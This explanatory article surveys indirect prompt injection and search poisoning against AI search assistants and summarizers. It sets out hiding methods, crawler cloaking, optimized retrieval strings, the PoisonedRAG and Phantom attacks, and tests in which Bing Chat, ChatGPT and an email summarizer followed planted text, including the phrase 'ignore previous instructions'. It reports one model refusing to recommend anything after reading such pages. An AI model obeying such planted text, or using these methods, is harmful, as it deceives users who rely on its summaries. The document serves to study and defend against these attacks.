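# Indirect prompt injection that corrupts AI answers and summaries

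## How text on a web page can change an AI assistant's answer

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT. These LLM applications often answer from material that strangers wrote, such as web pages, emails, and shared documents. An attacker puts instructions for the model into that material, and the model follows them while answering an ordinary question from someone else, who sees only the answer.

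The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first meant users typing instructions that overrode the developer's. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions for the assistant without using the application directly. If the assistant can send emails or run programs, a successful attack may lead to stolen data or unwanted actions. A planted instruction can also make an assistant's answers false, slanted or promotional, even when answering questions is all it can do.

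### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks a search assistant whether a particular camera is worth buying. The developer has already given the assistant standing instructions (the system prompt), such as to keep answers short and link to sources. The application searches the web and fetches a few pages, a step called retrieval. It converts the pages to text and combines them with the system prompt and the question into one long passage (the context). The model then writes its answer by continuing that passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

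*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025. It gives an example of such a context for a small financial assistant. The context contains a line from the developer asking for concise help, a user's question about a company's net income, the assistant's reply, a second question about cash flow, and two documents on the company's results from a database. Only the developer and the user are entitled to direct the assistant, but the text of the documents sits in the same passage as their words. NIST's glossary entry for *prompt injection* attributes the weakness to this combination of untrusted input with a prompt that a more trusted party wrote.

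### Text to report and text to obey

A person summarizing a recipe knows that "preheat the oven" is part of the recipe and not a request to them. An LLM has to work this out from context, where the user's commands and the web page's commands are both ordinary English. The two sources deserve different levels of trust, but *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that their text ends up in a single sequence of tokens, all processed by the same layers of the network. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

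Developers label each part of the context with a role, such as "system", "user" or "tool" (the usual role for retrieved pages), and train models to rank those roles by trust. OpenAI's announcement *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) treats reliable ranking as a key part of releasing a model safely. However, the accompanying research paper, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), describes robust ranking as difficult to train. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers labels, separators and written warnings useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

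In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that four models internally registered text that sounded like a user as coming from a user, even when it was labeled as tool output. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input, on identical web text under five different role labels, so that the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabeled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the labels determined how the models represented the speaker, the probe should have scored these messages near 0% "user". It scored them between 76% and 88% "user", depending on the model, and never above 20% "tool".

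In 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues gave an agent web pages to summarize, each containing a planted instruction to send away a file. The agent complied 2% of the time when the model registered the instruction least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered it most strongly. They tested only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the biggest commercial systems.

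Vassilev and colleagues compare the weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a field such as a website's search box and the database runs it. In both cases, data and instructions arrive through the same channel, so anyone who can supply data can also supply instructions. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar fix. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. LLMs have no equivalent setting, and David C doubts they ever will.

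### A camera page with a hidden line

In a hypothetical example, an online shop sells a camera called the Tarn 5. Visitors to the page see a photograph, an average rating of 2.1 out of 5, and reviews that complain about the battery and the focus. Below the reviews, the seller has hidden a sentence meant for AI systems by writing it in white text on a white background.

The search assistant fetches the page and keeps only its text. The model receives something like this, with a description in brackets in place of the planted sentence:

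> Tarn 5 compact camera. Average rating 2.1 out of 5 (340 reviews). Battery flat after forty minutes. Half my pictures are out of focus. Sent it back within a week. [A sentence telling AI systems to call the camera excellent and leave out the complaints.] Free delivery on orders over $50.

With the white lettering gone, nothing shows that the seller hid the sentence from shoppers. Without the planted line, the assistant might answer, "Buyers rate the Tarn 5 poorly. They report short battery life and unreliable focus." If the model follows the planted line, it might instead answer, "The Tarn 5 is an excellent compact camera and a safe choice for most people." The second answer can still include a genuine link to the shop's page. Anyone who clicked it would find the bad reviews, but people ask for a summary mainly to avoid reading the page themselves.

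Models rarely followed planted instructions in a test by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026). For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, they took 100 such instructions, unaltered, from real web pages and had 13 models summarize the pages. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text, and in 1.1% when they received either the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to signs that a line is hidden, which code and snapshots preserve but plain text loses. The HTML result makes the models look somewhat more resistant than they are, since a fifth of those trials ended in errors, mostly because the code was too long for the model. Snapshots provide a fairer comparison with plain text because only 3.5% of those trials ended in errors.

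A page can contain a planted instruction that has no effect, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success. Even when a model notices an injection, it may still follow it. In six trials, Khodayari and colleagues saw a model point out the malicious instruction and then comply with it, for example by switching to German.

### Ways of hiding text

Attackers hide planted instructions from people, and most of the methods are simple. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden prompts, names text in the color of its background as the most common one and notes that many academic papers have contained white-on-white prompts. Khodayari and colleagues got the same ranking from the public web. They opened pages in a browser and checked what kept each planted instruction out of sight:

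| Method | What happens to the text | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Color and contrast | It matches or nearly matches the background | 2,397 |
| Covering | Another element lies on top of it | 1,860 |
| Position | It falls outside the visible window | 1,802 |
| Tiny type | The letters are a pixel high or less | 1,358 |
| Tiny container | Its box is a pixel wide or high, or less | 851 |
| Display switched off | The browser has orders not to show it | 281 |

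Many instructions use several methods, so they appear in more than one row. The contrast test is also loose, so it will have caught some text that is merely faint.

These methods all act on a page's appearance, which plain-text extraction ignores. But about 70% of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in parts of a page or server response that browsers never display, such as code comments, data meant for search engines, and the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. An instruction in a header reaches the model only if the application passes headers on, and applications that extract plain text do not. Attackers therefore need a hiding place that suits how the application reads pages, which they may have to guess.

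*Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025), an experiment on web summaries, hid instructions in eight places, including image descriptions and the labels that screen readers read to blind users. Both have legitimate uses, so text that a sighted visitor cannot see does not prove an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe two more disguises: an attacker can encode the instruction and have the model decode it, or plant a short instruction that directs the model to a second page containing the rest. Sometimes an attacker does not need to hide anything, because the user never opens the page.

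### Planted instructions, false content and poisoned training data

A planted instruction works only if the model obeys it, but false content can mislead the user even when the model summarizes the page accurately. If the Tarn 5's seller had posted 300 invented five-star reviews instead of a hidden instruction, a faithful summary would still mislead the user, and a filter that looks for instructions would find nothing. False content doesn't require an attacker either. Greshake and colleagues point to early search chatbots that made factual mistakes and cited one another's errors without anyone manipulating them.

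Planted instructions and false content often appear together, and the terms for them overlap. "Search poisoning" is a convenient name for getting attacker-written pages retrieved so that they shape an answer, whether or not the pages contain instructions. Vassilev and colleagues' closest term for plain false content is "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker adds documents to the collection that an application searches, so that particular questions get the answer the attacker wants. They list it as a technique of indirect prompt injection, although such a document may simply state something untrue without giving any instructions.

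In training data poisoning, which is separate from prompt injection, an attacker tampers with the text a developer uses to build a model, months before anyone asks the model a question. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker might buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A model trained on that content might summarize wrongly whenever a certain phrase appears. Because the damage is in the model itself, it remains after the pages are gone. An instruction planted on a web page doesn't change the model, so it stops affecting answers once the page is gone, unless the application has saved the text in a memory of past conversations.

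### How NIST classifies the attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker must control. Training-data poisoning requires control of training data, while indirect prompt injection requires "resource control", the ability to change a document or web page that the system will take in while it runs. This control is easy to get. A website's owner has it over every page on the site, a customer who can post a review has a little, and someone who sends an email has it if the recipient's assistant reads the inbox. A web page can affect an answer only if the assistant's search finds it, and Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to use ordinary search engine optimization to raise their pages' rankings.

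The classification also depends on who is harmed. The user is the attacker in direct prompt injection, whereas in indirect prompt injection a third party attacks and, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, the victim is often the user. They divide the harm into three types. An attack on availability stops the system from working, for example by making the model complete a long, pointless task before it can answer. An attack on privacy obtains confidential information, such as the user's own data. An integrity violation makes the system work against its purpose and produce output that serves the attacker.

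Vassilev and colleagues classify corrupted answers under integrity, as entry NISTAML.027. They list three results that researchers have already demonstrated: incorrect summaries of sources, answers that the attacker specified, and the suppression of certain sources. The camera answer gives the seller's verdict, which is the second result, and drops the reviews, which is close to the third. Suppression is probably the hardest for a user to catch, because every sentence in the answer can be true.

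Some attackers want any wrong answer, while others want a particular one. Greshake and colleagues distinguish "arbitrarily wrong" summaries from "adversarially-chosen" ones, and security researchers call the two kinds of attack untargeted and targeted. Any error helps an attacker who wants people to stop trusting a search assistant, but the seller of the Tarn 5 gains only from praise for the camera. A garbled answer would not help the seller and might hurt. The attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which an attack succeeds, therefore depends on what researchers count as success. If 100 trials on the camera page produce 12 garbled answers and 5 that recommend the camera, the rate is 17% when any corrupted answer counts and 5% when only praise does.

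## Researchers' experiments with planted instructions and poisoned search results

### The 2023 attacks on Bing Chat

Greshake and colleagues tested attacks on mock applications they had built with OpenAI's models, including GPT-4. The applications could search, open pages and handle email, but the researchers prepared the text of every search result themselves. They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. They used Bing Chat for all their attacks on content because the mock applications did no real work that an attack could distort.

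Bing Chat could run in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and read the page the user was viewing. Greshake and colleagues opened local HTML files with instructions in the comments, then chatted with the assistant as a user would. This let them attack a commercial product without publishing anything that other people's searches might pick up.

One instruction told Bing Chat to summarize search results incorrectly and let the model choose the errors. Another described a person with conservative or liberal views and told the assistant to agree with that person. It named no issues, but Bing Chat's answers on different topics often leaned toward the person's politics. Other instructions made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize or include unlabeled advertising in its answers.

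The most elaborate result came from an instruction not to use The New York Times. When the researchers asked for US headlines, Bing Chat showed the Times among its links but left it out of the summary. When they asked about the newspaper, Bing Chat answered that the Times was known for misinformation and had lost its credibility. They asked for evidence, and it summarized a Wikipedia article on controversies at the Times and a list of the paper's corrections. In one session, Bing Chat ran a search and cited a report that Twitter had removed the paper's verification badge, as if that proved the Times had lost credibility.

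Further searches of this kind make a false claim harder to catch, since a user who asks for proof gets real links. It is less certain that the planted instruction caused the searches, because Greshake and colleagues note that their own follow-up questions may have prompted them. In the Einstein test, Bing Chat misreported an article that it summarized correctly without a planted instruction, but its earlier false answers were still in the context and may have contributed to the error.

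The experiments show that these attacks could work on a leading product of 2023, but they do not measure how often. Greshake and colleagues published example conversations without success rates, though they report that their instructions often worked on the first try. Their pages were not in a public search index, so they could not test whether a search would find them. They also ran no user study, and they acknowledge that the model sometimes gave answers too obviously false for most people to believe.

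### Two hurdles for the attacker

In the sidebar tests, the user had already opened the attacker's page. An attacker who relies on search has to get the page into the context first. For a single page, the two chances multiply:

> chance of success = chance that the application retrieves the page × chance that the page sways the answer once retrieved

Suppose 1,000 people ask a search assistant to recommend a compact camera, and the application retrieves the Tarn 5 page for 50 of them, or 5%. If the hidden line changes 40% of those answers, 20 people get the seller's recommendation, which is 2% of everyone who asked. An experimenter who pasted the page straight into the context would report a 40% success rate. The seller could double the 2% by doubling either the retrieval rate or the share of answers changed, but the instruction has no effect if the application never retrieves the page.

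Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that many experiments skip the first step of an attack, getting the planted text retrieved. When they added planted instructions to 11 standard collections of news, financial texts, scientific abstracts and other documents, and asked natural questions, the retrieval systems never returned the planted text. Such systems usually convert the question and every document into lists of numbers (embeddings) that represent their meaning, and return the documents closest to the question. A bare command to an AI model isn't close in meaning to a question about, for example, travel expenses.

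Chang and colleagues then put a short string of tokens, sometimes as few as ten, in front of the instruction. An algorithm chose the string by trying random candidates, keeping those that moved the text closest to the expected question, and generating more like them. The planted text was then retrieved almost every time across eight embedding models, and finding a string cost as little as $0.21 per question. The attacker has to guess roughly what the user will ask. The result applies most directly to collections of emails or company documents, because web search engines rank pages by more than closeness of meaning.

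### PoisonedRAG: false passages among millions of texts

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed an attack to overcome both hurdles. It targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) applications, which answer from retrieved documents. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and adds a few short texts that contain no instructions to the document collection.

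Each text consists of the target question followed by a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, in this example a report that Cook has left Apple for OpenAI. The attacker has an LLM write the passage, and generates another if a model given only that passage doesn't produce the false answer. About two attempts are enough on average. The question is included so that the text will be retrieved, because retrieval favors texts close in meaning to the question.

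Zou and colleagues tested planted texts on 100 factual questions from each of three standard question sets, adding five texts per question to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million. With GPT-4 writing the answers, the attack succeeded on 97%, 93% and 92% of the questions in the three sets. The attacker needed no access to the retrieval system or the model. On a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the success rates were between 94% and 100%.

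Two of their comparisons tested text designed either to be retrieved or to steer the model, but not both. When they planted only the question, the application retrieved every copy but gave the false answer just 3% of the time. When they planted strings optimized only to steer the model, the application retrieved none of them and gave the false answer 2% of the time.

The high success rates depend on a setup that favors the attacker. The application gave the model the five texts closest to the question, and the attacker had planted five, so in the first question set about 96% of what the model read came from the attacker. The success rate fell when the application retrieved more than five texts and so included more honest ones. It also fell, to between 52% and 72%, against an agent that could search several times before answering. But an attacker does not have to outnumber the honest texts.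 *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

### Phantom: one document and a trigger word

PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know the question. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) requires only one planted document and a trigger, which is a word or name that will appear in the question, such as "Xbox" or "LeBron James". The document opens with a string of tokens that moves it close to questions containing the trigger and away from all others, so the application retrieves it only for those questions. It also contains a command, such as to write something negative about the person or brand. For models that would resist the command, the attacker adds another optimized string to overcome their safety training.

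Chaudhari and colleagues tested six triggers with 25 real questions each, repeated three times. Retrieval failed for at most 10.7% of the questions. Four small open models gave the hostile opinion in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and trigger, and never without the attack. The planted command to refuse an answer worked in 67% to 100% of cases, but those figures overstate the attack's effect, because two of the four models already refused about half of the questions without it.

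These results fit the formula. The application retrieved the LeBron James document for 96% of the questions, and Llama 3 gave a hostile answer to 96%, so the document must have worked every time Llama 3 received it. Vicuna, another model, gave a hostile answer to 81%, or about 85% of the times it received the document.

Larger models resisted the attack better. The command to refuse worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 51% to 68% of cases and on GPT-4 in only 11% to 25%. Both used the same retrieval system, so the difference came from the models. Chaudhari and colleagues could not optimize a string against these models because the weights were private. They also planted a document in ChatRTX, an Nvidia product that answers questions about a user's own files, and ChatRTX produced a hostile answer about Xbox. They reported no success rate for this demonstration.

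### Pushing a product up the ranking

A seller can benefit from a higher place in an AI's recommendations even if the answer contains no false facts. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) added a specially crafted sequence of text to a product's information page. For both products they tested, this made the model more likely to list the product first.

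Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested the idea on working search assistants in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They created web pages for invented cameras and asked Bing Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing could recommend several cameras in one answer. It recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time when the camera's page was clean and 59.4% when the page contained a hidden instruction. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time. When choosing between two invented cameras, Bing recommended both if neither page had an instruction. The attack worked by removing the competitor from the recommendations, and Bing then favored the attacker's camera by 2.5 to 1.

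The requests told Bing to look on the researchers' own website, so these rates mostly measure the second factor. Nestaas and colleagues also ran a smaller test with an ordinary search. They hid a line in a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked high in search results. The line called that page the only reliable source on the lab. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the search assistant Perplexity both repeated the claim when asked about the lab. Bing and Perplexity often failed to cite the lab's main website, although it ranked first in the search results.

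An instruction on one site can also promote a page on another. Nestaas and colleagues planted one on an unrelated site to make Bing cite a single invented newspaper and ignore the rest. It worked at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successes Bing never mentioned the page that contained the instruction, so a user could not trace it. When several sellers attacked at once, each did better than if it had not attacked, but all of them got fewer recommendations than if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything after reading several such pages.

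*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024) also reports successful attacks on Perplexity, using websites that the researchers hosted. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, puts the gain at about three places in the ranking and notes that the experimenters supplied the page addresses themselves. It raises a similar objection to CORE, a 2026 attack with high success rates, because the experimenters gave the model a fixed list of ten products with the target always last. This setup tests whether a model will reorder a list, but not whether a search would find the product.

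By 2026, planted commands were no longer clearly the best way to raise a product's place in AI-written rankings. *SCI-Defense* (2026) found that the most effective attacks instead made better arguments for the product. The paper also presents a detector for such arguments, and a commercial service already uses it, so the researchers have an interest in the finding. Other experiments suggest the same, however.

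### Planted instructions against plain false content

Zou and colleagues compared the two methods most directly, testing false passages and planted instructions with the same questions and false answers. In one question set, where the application retrieved nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, false passages succeeded for 100% of the questions and instructions for 93%. In another, false passages succeeded for 69% and instructions for 62%, even though the application retrieved fewer of the false passages. In the third, instructions succeeded for 71% and false passages for 57%, but the application retrieved twice as many instructions as false passages. False passages with the question copied in front succeeded more often than instructions in all three sets. The model was PaLM 2, from 2023.

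Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, tested 17 newer models. They had an LLM write an unreliable web page for each of 300 test cases and placed it after the genuine results of a live Google search. The cases covered planted instructions, misinformation, bias, advertising and harmful output, with 60 of each. The table gives the attack success rates for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, in three kinds of application:

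| How the application searches | Planted instructions | Misinformation | All five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, using the user's exact words | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| The model decides when to search, up to three times | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| "Deep research": several rounds of searching and review | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |

Deep research nearly eliminated the effect of planted instructions, but most of the misinformation still worked. Misinformation also succeeded more often than planted instructions in the single-search application, averaging 73% against 55% across all 17 models. GPT-5 followed none of the planted instructions when it controlled its own searches, though some of the other pages still misled it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with control of its own searches was the safest combination, failing in 4.6% of trials overall.

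Developers have trained models to resist commands in retrieved text, but a false statement contains no command to resist. The misinformation was also about events after the models' training had ended, so the models couldn't check it against what they had learned. GPT-4.1-mini's overall failure rate fell from 50% to 37% when Dong and colleagues forced it to make nine searches instead of three.

These rates don't predict how often search assistants mislead people. Dong and colleagues guaranteed that every unreliable page reached the model, and they kept only test cases that had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. But they also used only one page per case and didn't tailor it to the model under attack, which could have lowered the rates. Each type of attack had its own questions, which may explain part of the gap between the rates for instructions and misinformation.

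Pages that were once accurate can also mislead models. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had gotten right without it. Across the models tested, outdated documents did the least damage on software questions, where they overturned 17% to 35% of correct answers. Larger models were not consistently more resistant than smaller ones.

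A single planted page is less likely to mislead an application that searches repeatedly. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment called Breadcrumbing, in which one planted page often had little influence because the agents followed up and cross-checked. Attacks succeeded considerably more often when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every search and make the entries support one another. Few attackers have that much control over a public search engine's results, though they might for a narrow topic with few competing pages.

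Planted instructions also still work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants were trying to cause harmful actions, so these rates don't apply directly to summaries. Attackers, like the contestants, can also keep trying until something works, so a low success rate per attempt offers limited reassurance.

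### An email summarizer and an algebra quiz

Two small tests from 2026 used documents that looked normal to a human reader. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes one from the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built a Microsoft Outlook add-in that sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5 for a summary, and wrote two versions of a business email. One contained 472 extra characters in white, size-zero type. This hidden notice gave a false invoice amount and date and told the model not to mention the notice. In Outlook, the only visible difference was a little extra white space.

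Gibney set the criteria for success in advance and ran each version ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false amount, more than five times the real one, and the false date. They also left out the real deadline and the name of a person in the visible email, and none mentioned the hidden notice. The ten summaries of the clean email had none of these errors.

The clean version is a proper control, so the hidden text clearly caused the change. The ten-out-of-ten result is little stronger evidence than a single run would be, because Gibney used one email and set the model to give the most repeatable output it could. Gibney deliberately left out every recommended safeguard. The add-in passed invisible text to the model, mixed the email's headers with its body, and gave it only a two-sentence instruction to summarize. The test shows how badly an unprotected summarizer can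 fail, but not whether any commercial one would. No version had the same text in plain view, so the test also can't separate the effect of hiding the instruction from the effect of the instruction itself.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for a complete answer sheet. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical, but the text that software extracts from the file also included a sixth problem, a quadratic equation, and several odder requests, including one for the assistant to identify itself.

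Both assistants ignored the odd requests but solved the sixth problem, and both pointed out that it wasn't on the printed page. Codex acknowledged the extra problem, wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content and not as instructions, and then solved the problem.

Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the four answer sheets show that the effect can happen but not how often. Howard also had no control over how the assistants read the PDF. Unlike the Forcepoint summaries, these answers were correct and disclosed where the extra problem came from, so nobody was deceived. Howard objects that the user asked for answers to the quiz, and the hidden text added work without the user's permission. But screen readers and searches also use a PDF's text layer, and someone who asks for a complete answer sheet might reasonably want it to cover everything in that layer.

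## What has been found in working products and on the public web

### Tests of ChatGPT's search

In December 2024, the Guardian tested ChatGPT's search function by building a fake product page for a camera and asking ChatGPT about it, according to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*. ChatGPT's answer matched the reviews when the page had only ordinary ones. When the page also had a hidden instruction to rate the camera favorably, the answer was always entirely positive, even if the visible reviews were bad.

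The Guardian also tested hidden text that contained glowing fake reviews but no instructions. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions*, this text also made ChatGPT's summary positive. Hidden text can therefore mislead people even if the model ignores every planted instruction.

The page with ordinary reviews served as a control and showed that ChatGPT didn't praise every camera. But the Guardian sent ChatGPT directly to its test page, whereas a real attacker would need to get the page into the search results. Accounts of the test also omit the number of trials.

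Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a way to get a page into ChatGPT's search results while hiding the planted instruction from everyone except ChatGPT. The security company noticed that ChatGPT's crawler (the program that fetches pages for it) sends recognizable headers with its requests. Tenable's website sent the instruction only to that crawler and a harmless page to all other visitors, a trick search engines call cloaking. Microsoft's search engine Bing, which supplied ChatGPT's results, indexed the harmless page. A suspicious user who followed the link would have seen nothing wrong, even in the page's code.

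Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on December 30, 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it two weeks later. OpenAI still hadn't fixed the problem when Tenable published its findings in March 2025. Tenable rated the problem medium severity and gave no success rate. Both tests used versions of ChatGPT from about two years ago, so they don't show how it behaves now.

### The hot dog champion

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, fooled several assistants in February 2026 without hidden text or instructions. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) recounts that the ranking drew on an invented event, the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the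 AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results repeated the claim. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

The subject made this easier, since a search for hot-dog-eating journalists would find few other pages and probably none that contradicted Germain's. Germain says in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he expects AI tools to do well on common knowledge, where many sources agree, and worse on product recommendations, recent news and local businesses. During the interview, the host searched Google for another of Germain's inventions, a ranking of traffic police by hula-hoop skill, and the AI Overview repeated that too.

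Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the hot dog title with a rival article, but the assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain attributes this to the BBC's report and several blog posts, which had by then repeated the original claim. The BBC's report said the claim was false, so if Germain is right, exposing the hoax helped keep the claim in the assistant's answers.

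Germain also found companies using this method on more serious subjects. In one case, an AI tool took its information about a medical product from a fake study that a company had put online. Germain mentions an unnamed study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a list in which a company ranked its own product first. Such a list is biased but not necessarily false, so the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT misled anyone.

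Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI-written answers in its search, and sites that break them may rank lower in the results or disappear from them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026) dates the change to May 2026. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects it to the BBC's investigation, although Google says it only clarified rules it already enforced. The policies also forbid cloaking and text hidden to manipulate search engines.

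### Counting planted instructions on the web

To find out how many web pages contain planted instructions, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variations, and searched the sample for them.

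Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, but many came from harmless text, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers checked the matches, judging near-identical ones as a group, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, bringing the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The per-million rate can't include these extra pages because they came from searches for the phrases, not from checking a known number of pages.

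The 9,676 pages in Common Crawl belonged to only 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions themselves. Another 18% were in material that a platform publishes for others, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts. Strangers therefore rarely slipped instructions into someone else's page. Most of the text was also copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all the instructions from the three sources.

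Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by apparent purpose:

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protect content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in a job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
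| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Some instructions have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than 15,387. Many site owners apparently wanted to annoy or keep out the companies that collect web pages for AI. Only the reputation category, about 10% of the instructions, matches what the seller of the Tarn 5 wanted. It includes 1,040 instructions that promote content or a product, 502 that demand a positive review, and 48 that recommend a job candidate to software that screens applications. More than a third of the category comes from one website, which repeated on 540 pages the claim that it was the authoritative source.

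The reputation category also leaves out some instructions that could corrupt an answer. Another website had 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the user to a particular domain instead. The category can't include all of them, because 541 of its 1,521 instructions are the authoritative-source claim. A summarizer that obeyed a request for random numbers would also give a corrupted answer, though the corruption would be obvious.

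Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the Common Crawl pages, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained a planted instruction. The instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth, although job boards and shopping sites had higher rates even among popular sites. Search assistants probably retrieve less popular sites less often, so a rate per million pages doesn't measure how many people received an affected answer.

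The real number of planted instructions is higher than the count. A search for known English phrases misses other languages, unusual wording and text inside images. It could easily miss the hidden line on the Tarn 5 page, because an instruction to call the camera excellent needn't tell AI systems to ignore anything. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the confirmed instructions were meant to replace the model's task, but that is partly because they searched for phrases that do so. Common Crawl also lacks most pages behind a login, and its crawler would have received a clean page from any website that used Tenable's trick. Articles like Germain's contain no instructions, so they aren't in the count.

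### How often models followed them

In the summarization test by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed 3.9% of these instructions in plain text, 1.1% in HTML or snapshots, and 0.2% in the raw server response, which contains the page's code and the headers. Across all four formats, the 13 models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested which planted instructions plain-text extraction removes. Saxton published a fake council page about garbage collection, with a subscription price of £52, and planted six instructions in it. One was to tell the user that the subscription was free. The text extractors dropped the instructions in a code comment and an image description but kept the other four, including white text on a white background and a block set not to display in browsers. The extractors ignored the styling that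 hid this text, so the model received it as ordinary page text, in the same form as the collection days.

HTML keeps the styling, but errors on overlong pages explain part of the lower rate at which models followed injected instructions in that format. Errors ended 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the runs with raw responses. Excluding failed runs raises the HTML rate from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. This adjustment may be too small, because the small models followed instructions most often and also had the most errors.

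Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Across all formats, the rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% (5 of 800 runs) for the two models with private weights, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. These two pointed out the instruction in a quarter of their runs. Size doesn't fully explain these differences, since the medium-sized open models also had a rate of 0.6%, half that of the large open models.

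All these rates are far below the 55% average that Dong and colleagues measured for planted instructions in single-search applications. Their test pages were about the user's question, and they kept only pages that had already worked on a small model. Most of the instructions from the public web are cruder, and many are unrelated to what a user might ask.

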